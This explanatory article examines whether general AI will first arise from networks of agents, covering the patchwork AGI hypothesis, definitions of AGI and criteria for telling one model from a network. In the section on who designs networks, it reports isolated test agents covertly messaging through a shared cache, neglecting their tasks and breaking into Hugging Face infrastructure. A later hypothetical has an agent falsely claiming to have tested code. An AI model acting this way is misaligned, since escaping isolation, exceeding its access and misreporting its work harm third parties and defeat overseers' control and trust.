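# Will general AI capability first emerge from networks of specialized agents?

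## What the claim says, and its three versions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, though researchers disagree about the threshold. Some researchers think the first AGI will be a network of agents, tools and coordinating software in which no part is general on its own. Most writers on the subject assume instead that it will be a single system, which a company will train, test and find to have crossed the threshold. The network idea has a precedent in Comprehensive AI Services, a model of advanced AI that the researcher K. Eric Drexler published in 2019, and it has become less abstract as AI companies have turned from chatbots to teams of agents.

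*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026), gives a small example in which someone wants a financial analysis of a company. Agent A plans the work and sends Agent B to search for market news and corporate filings. Agent C, which specializes in parsing documents, pulls figures such as revenue and net income out of the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends from C's figures and B's market news. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. In this example, the four agents together can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

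This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A *model* is a single trained neural network with fixed weights, the numbers that result from training. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can pursue a task over many steps. Agent B, for example, can search, read the results and search again. A *tool* is a program or service that an agent calls and that pursues no task of its own, like B's search engine or D's code interpreter. A model's *scaffold*, or harness, is the ordinary software around it that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and control flow. Agent A is the *orchestrator*, the component that splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A *handoff* is a transfer of work from one agent to another, usually through a written summary. The four agents together are an *agent network*.

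Treating agents and models as the same thing causes a good deal of confusion. Four agents may run on four different models or all on the same one.

### The exact claim

The collective-first claim is that the first AI system to meet the AGI threshold will be an agent network in which no model meets the threshold alone.

This claim is only about order. It would be true even if a single model reached AGI a month later and made the network obsolete. It is also narrower than the common observation that teams of agents get more done than single agents. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, argues that the frontier of AI lies in what a colony of models can accomplish together, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a team of specialized language models can outperform a generalist on complex tasks. The collective-first claim could be false even if both are right,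 because a team can outperform its best member after that member has already reached AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes that later stage, in which agents that are each already AGI combine into structures such as fully automated corporations and together reach superintelligence.

If "alone" means bare weights, nearly any working system would count as more than the model, because a model with no software around it cannot open a file. It is more informative to compare the network with a single agent that has all of the network's tools. On that comparison, the financial example is weaker than it looks. Tomašev and colleagues don't say which models run agents A to D. If all four run on the same model and differ only in their tools, one agent with a search engine, a document parser and a code interpreter might write the whole report. In the example, no agent can do the job by itself partly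 because each has only some of the tools. The example illustrates how agents divide work, but it gives no reason to think that they have to.

The opposing view, the generalist-first claim, is that either a single general model reaches AGI first, or any network that gets there earlier gets its generality from such a model. The second possibility makes this view less opposed to the collective-first claim than it sounds. Suppose a thousand copies of one broad model, each slightly below the AGI threshold, cross it together. Both sides could say they predicted this, since a network was first but its breadth came from a single model. Which side has the better case depends on what the parts of the network are.

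### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

The best-known recent statement of the collective-first view is the patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. They hypothesize that this level of capability first appears "through coordination in groups of sub-AGI individual agents with complementary skills and affordances". An agent's affordances are what its tools and permissions let it do. They describe the hypothesis as highly plausible and deserving of serious consideration, which is a weaker claim than a forecast.

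The mechanism is delegation, in which an agent that receives a task routes it to whichever agent has the highest skill or the right tools. If no agent is good enough, the network breaks the task into smaller parts, reframes it, or has several agents work on it jointly. This, they argue, lets the group get around any one member's limits on how much text it can hold in view at once, what its training data covered, and which tools it can reach. The network might become a patchwork AGI gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody introduces an orchestrator that is better at dividing and assigning work. It might also happen without a central orchestrator, if agents can find one another and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

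The hypothesis rests on the observation that current models are uneven. The same model can reason at PhD level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Some of the paper's other evidence is already out of date. It says most models can complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, but frontier models in late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The unevenness is better support than the three-hour figure, because a model can improve a great deal and still have gaps. But the hypothesis also assumes that single models won't improve fast enough to close those gaps before a network reaches general capability.

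### Specialists, mixed generalists and copies

The collective-first claim has three versions, which differ in what the network consists of. People who argue for the claim often don't distinguish between them. In the *specialist version*, each agent is strong in one domain and weak outside it. In the *mixed-generalist version*, the agents are different general-purpose models, each still below AGI. In the *copies version*, the agents are instances of one model with different instructions.

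To illustrate the difference, suppose AGI requires a score of 7 out of 10 in each of law, mathematics and writing.

| Version | Scores of the members (law, mathematics, writing) | Best score in each field |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | (9, 2, 2), (2, 9, 2), (2, 2, 9) | (9, 9, 9) |
| Mixed-generalist | (8, 6, 8), (6, 8, 8) | (8, 8, 8) |
| Copies | (6, 8, 8), (6, 8, 8), (6, 8, 8) | (6, 8, 8) |

If the network only has to send each task to its strongest member, the specialists and the mixed generalists pass and the copies fail, however many copies there are. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and AI, makes the same point more generally, that people differ in their strengths and weaknesses whereas copies of one AI model overlap. Copies can still gain from working together by splitting up a long job, trying many approaches at once,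 or checking each other's work, but these gains don't come from differences in skill. The table also makes the first two versions look better than they are, because real tasks often draw on law, mathematics and writing at once, and then something has to combine the parts.

The specialist version is the boldest and the furthest from what a generalist-first researcher would accept. Gharbawi, in *The gathering swarm*, an essay on a blog for Bank of England staff, holds that agents "each specialized in narrow tasks" might together give rise to general intelligence. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) defends the same picture on philosophical grounds, arguing that human intelligence is largely a matter of brittle expertise in particular domains, so an "archipelago" of specialized experts would be genuinely general intelligence. The argument from cheap specialized services supports this version most,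 because the savings come from narrow parts. The argument from complementary skills supports it too. Its weak point is the orchestrator, which has to understand every kind of task well enough to divide it and judge the results. If the orchestrator is a general model, the network contains what it was supposed to do without. The success of tool use is evidence both for and against this version, because a general model that calls a chess engine gets the specialist's strength without any second agent.

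With mixed generalists, the orchestrator is easier to explain because any member can attempt the job. Complementary skills still matter, though the gaps to fill are smaller. The arguments from common protocols and network effects also apply, since they concern how agents from different developers find one another and trade work. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, is an example of a mixed group. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes 27 agents that run for eight hours a day with a shared goal, a group chat and a computer each, on projects such as opening merchandise stores and forecasting AI progress. Kozobarich calls it a field site and not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show whether the group is more general than its best member. This version is vulnerable to absorption, in which a newer model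 does by itself what previously took several agents. Two models that each lack a different skill needed for AGI can qualify together, but a later model with both skills would qualify alone.

Different arguments support the copies version. Breaking long tasks into steps for separate agents helps even when the agents are identical, because each starts with a clear view of its own part. The argument that intelligence has always been social also supports this version, if groups are clever because of the exchange between members and not only because members know different things. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes an agent that meets a hard problem, starts new copies of itself, gives them different subtasks and combines the results. Any copy can do the same with its own subtask.

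The largest public case of agents working together comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The run took 88 hours and 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 13 million tokens per agent. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, explained the reasoning behind such systems to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026). He said that models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so many agents think in parallel. He considers this less efficient than having one agent think for longer, because no single agent in the group has all the context.

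If Brown is right, a network of copies mainly saves time, and whether it can be the first AGI depends on whether the threshold includes a deadline. With no deadline, one agent could in principle do what the network does if it ran long enough, and the capability should be attributed to the model. If AGI has to finish a task about as fast as people do, a network of copies could meet the threshold when no single copy does. The collective-first claim would then be true, but in its least surprising form.

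### Who designs the network, and who works in it

A company can design an agent network by choosing its members, its orchestrator and the rules for handoffs. A network can also form spontaneously when agents that belong to strangers interact through markets or common protocols. Tomašev and colleagues mention the designed kind but care more about the spontaneous kind, because nobody may notice when it becomes generally capable. Gharbawi considers only the spontaneous kind, in which general intelligence arises from the bottom up, as an ant colony builds and navigates with no ant in charge. His evidence is mostly analogies like this one, and he concedes that existing distributed systems lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence needs.

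Some cases fall between a designed network and an open market. Imas and colleagues report that during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared software cache and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents later broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had designed this network, but its agents were being tested together, not trading on behalf of strangers. The episode is good evidence that agents can organize themselves without being told to, but not that their general competence was growing, since they organized around false beliefs about how they would be graded and neglected their assigned tasks.

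Human workers also complicate the claim. An agent network can hire a person for a job it cannot do, and a network that may hire people for anything is generally capable in a trivial sense, because people are. Tomašev and colleagues still count a network as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the objectives, do all the coordinating, and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. The physical work seems harmless here, given that AGI is about cognitive tasks. The expert work is harder to excuse, because a network that pays a radiologist to read a scan cannot read the scan itself.

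Their text is not consistent on this point. In an earlier passage they describe AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which humans mainly orchestrate and verify. That economy would fail the later test, because the people orchestrating it are doing the coordinating. Evans and colleagues go further and expect the important systems to be hybrids, including arrangements in which one person directs many agents. Such hybrids may well matter more than any purely artificial network, but they don't test the collective-first claim, which is about what AI can do without relying on a human's general competence.

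### Who holds what

According to Tomašev and colleagues, Drexler argued that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinated services, each with a bounded task, than from one monolithic agent. Tomašev and colleagues themselves think AGI may first appear as a patchwork of sub-AGI agents, and their paper allows for all three versions: narrow specialists, varied agents with complementary skills, and copies of a single base model. Evans and colleagues believe that the path to more powerful AI runs through "composing richer social systems", but they doubt that "human scale" is clear enough to serve as a threshold, so they do not quite make the claim about a date. Two of them come closer to it in a later essay, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), where they write that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective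 capacities exceed those of any one model.

Fewer people have argued explicitly for the generalist-first view, perhaps because it has long been the default. Tomašev and colleagues complain that most safety research assumes a monolithic AGI. Brown comes closest to stating the view outright. 许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, a Chinese report of the Patel interview, quotes him as crediting the Navier–Stokes result mainly to a general and very strong model, with the multi-agent method contributing at most 10%. Brown's job is multi-agent systems, so his estimate is worth taking seriously, but he made it in conversation and about one mathematical result. It is also hard to say what 10% of the credit means if neither the model nor the network would have finished in 88 hours without the other.

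### How frontier systems are built in late 2026

The typical frontier system in late 2026 is a large general model in a harness that gives it tools, memory and, for big jobs, other agents to work with. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the company used its September developer conference to introduce agents that take on ongoing responsibilities and to open ChatGPT as a place where people and agents work together. 赛博禅心's account of the event, *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), reports that one harness underlies the coding agent Codex, the office product ChatGPT Work and the always-on personal agents called Dots. Employers can configure "specialist dots" for accounting, marketing or legal work, where "specialist" refers to the agent's job. OpenAI also sells general models at different prices, including one that comes close to its flagship's intelligence at a fifth of the cost, which gives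 developers a reason to mix models. Neely's *Agent networks* (2026) reports that Bratton and colleagues put more emphasis on mixing and consider the best agents today to be frameworks that divide work among several models. On either description the main parts are general models, and the networks closest to the frontier look much more like the copies and mixed-generalist versions than like a society of narrow specialists.

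## Whether a system of many models can count as AGI

Researchers have disagreed about what counts as AGI for as long as they have used the term. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems usable "in essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed", according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's 2007 book added that such systems should "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created. An agent network could meet Gubrud's definition whatever it consisted of, but it could fall short of Goertzel and Pennachin's even if it did every job its builders had prepared it for.

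Later definitions divide in roughly the same way. Some concern only what a system can do, so the number of models inside makes no difference. Others also require the system to learn, to be unified, or to use little data or energy, and a network may not meet one or more of these requirements.

### Definitions by performance

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They had collected more than 70 earlier definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is:

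$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum runs over E, the set of all computable environments with capped rewards. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

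Legg and Hutter's formula for measuring intelligence places "no limits on the internal workings of the agent". The agent could even be a person pushing buttons. A network of models qualifies as an agent if it takes in one stream of observations and produces one stream of actions. Critics object that a gigantic look-up table of answers might then count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept this, and say they don't care how a system works if it succeeds across a huge range of environments.

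The weights make it hard for a collection of specialists to score well. Suppose a network contains a million experts, each perfect in one environment that takes 100 bits to describe and useless everywhere else. Together they add a million times 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴, to the network's score. Mastering a single 10-bit environment adds 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. There will always be more environments than experts, and a system in an unfamiliar environment has to work out what brings rewards there, so a system that can't learn will score badly even though the formula has no separate term for learning.

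OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the easiest definition for a network to satisfy. The word "systems" is plural, "most" allows the network to fall short at some work, and a developer could cover one occupation at a time. The main obstacle is "highly autonomous", which would exclude a network in which people assign jobs to the agents.

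*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) grades systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how many kinds of task they can do). The first of its six principles, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists them, is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes", so for now a network of models with enough breadth would count as AGI. Morris and colleagues chose this principle because researchers understand so little of what happens inside many AI systems. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that they might bring processes back into the definition if that changes.

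According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a general system in Morris and colleagues' scheme performs a wide range of tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. One prerequisite is an ability like knowing when to ask a person for clarification. The survey also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing, as they say Morris and colleagues do, and propose five levels instead. Five levels would suit a patchwork of models that broadens one skill at a time, though there might then be no single date on which it became AGI.

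*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, defines an AGI as "roughly as intelligent as a single human", meaning it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. The paper discusses collectives only at the level of superintelligence (ASI), where it allows that one ASI may consist of millions of instances. It sets the bar for ASI very high, partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. That works for superintelligence, but it leaves open whether a collective can count as an AGI.

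Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and metacognition, and compare a system's score in each with the scores of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They recommend testing "the system as a whole, including any built-in tools or modules", because companies often don't disclose the parts and because the brain has modules too. They admit that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. If the system can look up the answers, a memory test about historical events tests only its ability to search. They say the comparison group should at least get the same tools.

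Giving people the same tools as the AI creates a new problem when the AI is a network of agents, because its specialist agents could count as either tools or parts of the system. If they are tools, the people should have them too, and the network must compete with people who can use its own specialists. If they are parts of the system, the network only has to match people working without them. The same network could therefore pass or fail depending on how its specialists are classified.

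### Definitions by learning, unity or efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how little built-in knowledge and experience a system needs to become good at unfamiliar tasks. Skill alone doesn't count as intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any amount of it with enough training data. Adding a radiology agent gives a network a new skill, but the data used to train that agent count against the network. The network could still score well by learning a new card game in a few rounds, whether one agent did the learning or several pooled their guesses. Chollet's definition therefore allows for intelligent networks but gives no credit for adding specialists, which is how the specialist version of the collective-first claim expects networks to become general.

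*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes both performance and learning in its definition. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To measure this, it adapts the tests that psychologists use on people and divides 100 points equally among ten abilities. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new information.

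This scheme does not rule out a system made of parts, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the missing memory might come as a module. But they warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness, for example by rereading a long transcript because it cannot remember, or by searching because it cannot reliably recall. Agent networks do both constantly. If a folder of notes is a network's only long-term memory, the network might score low on memory. Speed is also one of the ten abilities and includes reaction time, so a network would lose points for handoffs on simple questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves unclear whether a system passes if it performs only when prompted. A network that needs a person to start every subtask might pass or fail depending on the answer.

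Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive, one with a weaker threshold and one with a stronger one. Both require "a single unified software system". This excludes a set of sub-systems cobbled together, each specialized in one of the tests. One sign of unity is that the system can explain its reasoning on a test question. A network of specialists would therefore not count, while several generalists behind one interface might. Other forecasts have no such rule. In the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues have run since 2016, the milestone is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The plural "machines" allows any number of specialists, though "every task" is a much harder standard to meet.

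### Three test cases

Three imaginary systems show how much these differences matter. The *directory* is a vast collection of narrow experts with an index that sends each request to the expert with the right label. The *company* is a large firm staffed by people, which is the usual model for a capable collective even though it isn't artificial. The *frozen network* does every task on a long list as well as a person but cannot learn any others. Most of the conclusions below are inferences from the wording of the definitions, since few people who define AGI have said whether systems like these would count.

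| Definition | Directory | Company | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Low score | High score | Low score |
| OpenAI's charter | Passes if it covers most paid work and runs itself | Passes | Passes until the work changes |
| Morris and colleagues | Fails on learning new skills | Passes | Fails on learning new skills |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Passes if it covers most cognitive tasks | Far above the AGI threshold | Probably passes |
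| Burnell and colleagues | Fails on learning | Passes | Fails on learning |
| Chollet | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Loses points on memory and on combined abilities | Passes | At most about 90% |
| Metaculus | Fails on unity | Unclear | Passes if unified |

A directory that sends each task to a specialized model does better on tests of single abilities than on tests that combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory together, and Burnell and colleagues include problem solving and social cognition among their ten faculties to test such combinations. A directory can find one model for sound and another for images, but neither can follow the plot alone. Legg and Hutter saw a related problem with giving human IQ tests to machines. Using these tests means assuming that the subject is more than a collection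 of algorithms for answering IQ questions, which is a safe assumption about a person but not about a computer.

The company passes almost all of these tests, but this gives little support to the collective-first claim, because the company can take most of them by giving them to one competent employee. Its employees are already general, so it is a precedent for networks of generalists and offers little evidence about networks of specialists. A better analogy for a network of specialists would be a firm in which each employee could do only one thing and could never be retrained, but no such firm exists.

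The company is also too large a comparison for this question. *From AGI to ASI* uses it as a yardstick for superintelligence, which should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say they mean human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". To be the first AGI, a network has to match one person, who knows much less than a company but can learn a new job.

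For that reason, the frozen network is the most important of the three. Most of the definitions exclude it. The definition behind the patchwork AGI hypothesis does too, because learning new tasks is something humans routinely do. A patchwork AGI therefore needs some way to acquire skills that none of its members has.

A network might be able to learn even if every model in it had fixed weights. If it noticed a gap in its abilities, gathered data and trained a new specialist by itself, it would have learned something that none of its original members had. If developers carried out those steps, the learning would be theirs. *From AGI to ASI* points out that the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method together, not with the finished model. By the same reasoning,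 a network's training process is part of the system if it runs without people.

### The archipelago of experts

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that something like the directory would not be intelligent, because they distinguish capability from intelligence. They define intelligence as "the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems". A coarse-graining is a description that leaves out most of the detail and still predicts what will happen. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists extend by analogy from gravity to electrostatics, sound and electromagnetism. A calculator contains many efficient methods but cannot draw analogies between them or adapt them to new uses. They write that a gifted mathematician is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators", because mathematicians explain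 more and more with a few ideas.

Krakauer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people and monkeys learned two sets of associations between arbitrary symbols. Both species formed the same kind of neural representation of the underlying pattern by trial and error, but people could also form it within minutes of having the task explained in words. Krakauer and colleagues regard this ability to reorganize after a short explanation as a mark of intelligence, and wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a language model.

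The philosopher Daniel Kilov replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that most human thinking would fail this standard. In a 1980 study by Gick and Holyoak, people read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting up his army and converging on it from all sides. They then had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When the story was part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another version, the experimenters told people to use the story, and all of them succeeded.

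Human expertise transfers poorly to unfamiliar problems. Neurologists perform poorly on cardiac cases, radiologists are no better than anyone else at *Where's Waldo?*, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices with a tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov concludes that experts succeed mostly by accumulating patterns. He argues that if such brittle expertise counts as intelligence in people, it should also count in a machine made of millions of narrow modules.

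He grants that the inverse square law is a case of real transfer, but suspects that some scientists who seem to have a gift for such discoveries are just lucky. He imagines 10,000 people who each flip a coin 20 times, and says that about ten will get 15 or more heads by chance. The correct figure is about 200, which strengthens his point.

The evidence is persuasive about how experts perform, but much less so about generality. A neurologist who misreads cardiac cases can retrain as a cardiologist, and the accountants could eventually learn the new law, but a collection of separate modules has no way to learn a new skill. The argument from consistency may show that each module is intelligent in the way that a chess master's skill is intelligent. But nobody considers a chess master generally intelligent because of chess alone, and adding a million other separate skills gives breadth without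 showing that the system could cope with tasks outside them.

Kilov has a reasonable answer to the point about retraining. He says that people who learn to apply an idea in a new field usually do it by accumulating knowledge of that field, so the cardiologist has also added an island. An archipelago that trained its own new experts would do the same. This seems right, but it changes the proposal, because the general part of that system would be whatever recognizes that an expert is missing and trains one. Krakauer and colleagues could say that this is the intelligence they had in mind.

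Krakauer and colleagues' own position has a different weakness, which is that it requires intelligence to be efficient. They reserve the word for solving problems quickly and "with a minimal expenditure of energy". By that standard the Navier–Stokes run could count as brute force, even though it did the work of gifted mathematicians. Legg and Hutter had rejected such a requirement years earlier. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we would not call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter do reward systems that learn quickly from experience, and that kind of efficiency seems more relevant to generality than energy use. Krakauer and colleagues also hold that behaviour alone cannot establish emergence in a language model, and that researchers have to find the compressed representations inside it. This may be a sensible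 scientific standard, but it would make it very hard to say when AGI had arrived.

### What this means for "first"

Some people think single models passed the threshold for AGI years ago. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits Bubeck and colleagues with explicitly claiming that large language models show a form of general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further, saying the best language models were already AGI because they could converse about almost anything. According to The Decoder, Morris and colleagues replied that this criterion sets no standard for how well a system has to perform. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right, general capability has already emerged in single models, before networks of specialized agents achieved it.

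Thresholds can be much higher. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition by Suleyman and Bhaskar in which an AGI performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". Between these extremes, the choice of definition can make it easier or harder for a network to qualify. OpenAI's charter favours networks, since a developer can cover the economy one occupation at a time. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues is less favourable, because the largest gap they found was in long-term memory, and adding more agents with the same gap doesn't fill it. Under the Metaculus wording, a patchwork of narrow specialists cannot qualify as the first AGI however capable it becomes, so a forecast of a late date on that question is not evidence that such a patchwork will arrive late.

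## Where one model ends and a network of agents begins

Telling whether a network of agents reached AGI before any single model did requires counting models, which is hard in many current systems. A large language model may contain hundreds of components called experts, and people still call it one model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it described a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them as one "unified system". If an agent starts ten copies of itself, the result is arguably eleven agents running on one model.

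Five questions could decide such cases:

1. Did the parts learn together or apart?
2. Do they pass each other internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output) or text?
3. Do they share a memory, or does each have its own?
4. Could a part still do useful work if someone took it out?
5. Do the parts have separate owners and goals?

Which question people use matters because the answers can differ. They agree at the extremes, but most of the systems relevant to the collective-first claim are somewhere in the middle.

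### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, proposed a general way to find the parts of a system. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are much weaker than the interactions within them but still matter.

His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside. The walls between rooms insulate well, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperature evens out within each room in a few hours, but differences between rooms take a few days to disappear. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference. In a table of these rates that groups the cubicles by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is below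 some small number ε. Each room behaves almost independently of the others over short periods. Over long periods it depends on them only "in an aggregate way", so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

Agents that exchange text seem to meet the first condition easily. In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of how models communicate, Liu (2026) calculates that a token can carry at most 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state behind it has capacity for more than 40,000. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a message can contain many tokens and much of that capacity may hold nothing another agent could use. Still, far more information passes between the layers of a model than between two agents.

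The condition about aggregates fits agents less well. A room responds only to the average temperature next door, but one wrong word in a handoff between agents can ruin the work that follows. If an agent falsely reports that it has tested a program, that short message may have a large effect. Simon's test therefore identifies parts in an agent network but doesn't show that they are independent in any way that matters for the result.

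### How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts model has many parts that almost everyone counts as one model. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced a sparse form of the design, in which only a few parts run at a time. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains a number of small networks, the experts, and a gate that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is:

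$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i E_i(x)$$

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)_i is the weight that the gate gives to that expert. The gate multiplies x by a matrix of learned numbers to get a score for each expert. It adds some random noise, keeps the k highest scores, and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 after the noise, and k is 2. The top two get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The other two get zero and don't run, which saves computation.

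The choice happens again for every token in every such layer. DeepSeek (2026) uses 384 of these experts per layer in its V4-Pro model, plus one that every token passes through. Six of the 384 run for any given token, and only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion weights are active at a time. In the first few layers, a fixed rule assigns the experts based only on which token it is.

Experts of this kind are very different from the specialists in the collective-first claim. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats, on a newer model, a test that Jiang and colleagues ran on Mixtral in 2024. Most experts receive each kind of text at or below the rate at which it occurs in the whole collection, whereas experts that specialized by subject would lead each kind to go mostly to a few of them. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) found that deeper layers use nearly the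 same experts for unrelated inputs.

Specialization does exist at a finer scale. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected the 6.25% of neurons inside the experts that contributed most on text from one domain, such as medicine or code. Two samples from the same domain had 58–74% of these neurons in common, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. The neurons for a domain are spread over many experts, though they cluster in some more than others, so the model's medical part, if it has one, is not a single expert.

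### The five criteria applied

GPT-5's router picked a model according to the type and difficulty of the question. When an agent copies itself, each copy sees only what the original passes to it. A company can train an orchestrator to delegate to other models and sell the combined system as a single model, as Sakana AI does with Fugu. Agents that belong to different companies can exchange messages without having a common designer.

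In the table, "one" means that a criterion favours counting the system as one model, and "many" means that it favours counting a network.

| System | Training | Link | Memory | Removal | Owner and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layer | One: joint training | One: activations | One: shared | One: an expert can't work alone | One |
| Product that routes queries | Many: separate models | Many: text | One: the same conversation | Many: each model works alone | One |
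| Copies with fresh contexts | One: the same weights | Many: text | Many: separate contexts | Many: each copy works alone | One |
| Trained orchestrator sold as one model | Mixed: the orchestrator may learn while the others stay fixed | Many: text | Many: separate contexts | Many: the other models work alone | Mixed: one seller, perhaps several owners |
| Agents of different companies | Many | Many | Many | Many | Many |

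The criteria agree only in the top and bottom rows. Tallying them doesn't help with the rest. The routed product and the copies each count as "one" by two criteria and "many" by three, yet they are nearly opposites, since the copies share weights but have separate memories, while the routed models have different weights but share a conversation.

Even the top row depends on how the developer trains the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mixture-of-experts model for organizations that can't share their data. Each organization freezes a copy of the same public model and trains one new expert beside it on its own data. The experts then go into a single model without joint training, and deleting an expert's entry in the gate removes it. With datasets that stood in for private ones, the combined model beat the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tasks. It even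 improved on some tests where no single dataset had helped. The separate training and removal make this look like a network, but its internal links make it one model, and each expert still needs the public model's other layers to work.

DeepSeek built V4 by training separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then training one model to imitate all of them. The finished model has a single set of weights.

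### Models that exchange internal states

The second criterion used to be easy to apply, because separate language models could exchange only text. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct connection. As a language model reads, each of its layers stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, in the KV cache. The model uses this cache when it processes later tokens. In the paper's method, two models read the same question, and a trained network called a fuser translates the first model's cache into a form the second can use. The fuser adds the result to the second model's own cache, with a learned switch for each layer that can turn the transfer off. The second model then writes the answer. The weights of both models stay fixed throughout.

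Fu and colleagues tried this on two small models that scored 35.5% and 38.4% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the second model read a written analysis by the first, the pair scored 41.0%. With the fuser, the pair scored 42.9% and answered in 0.40 seconds instead of 1.52.

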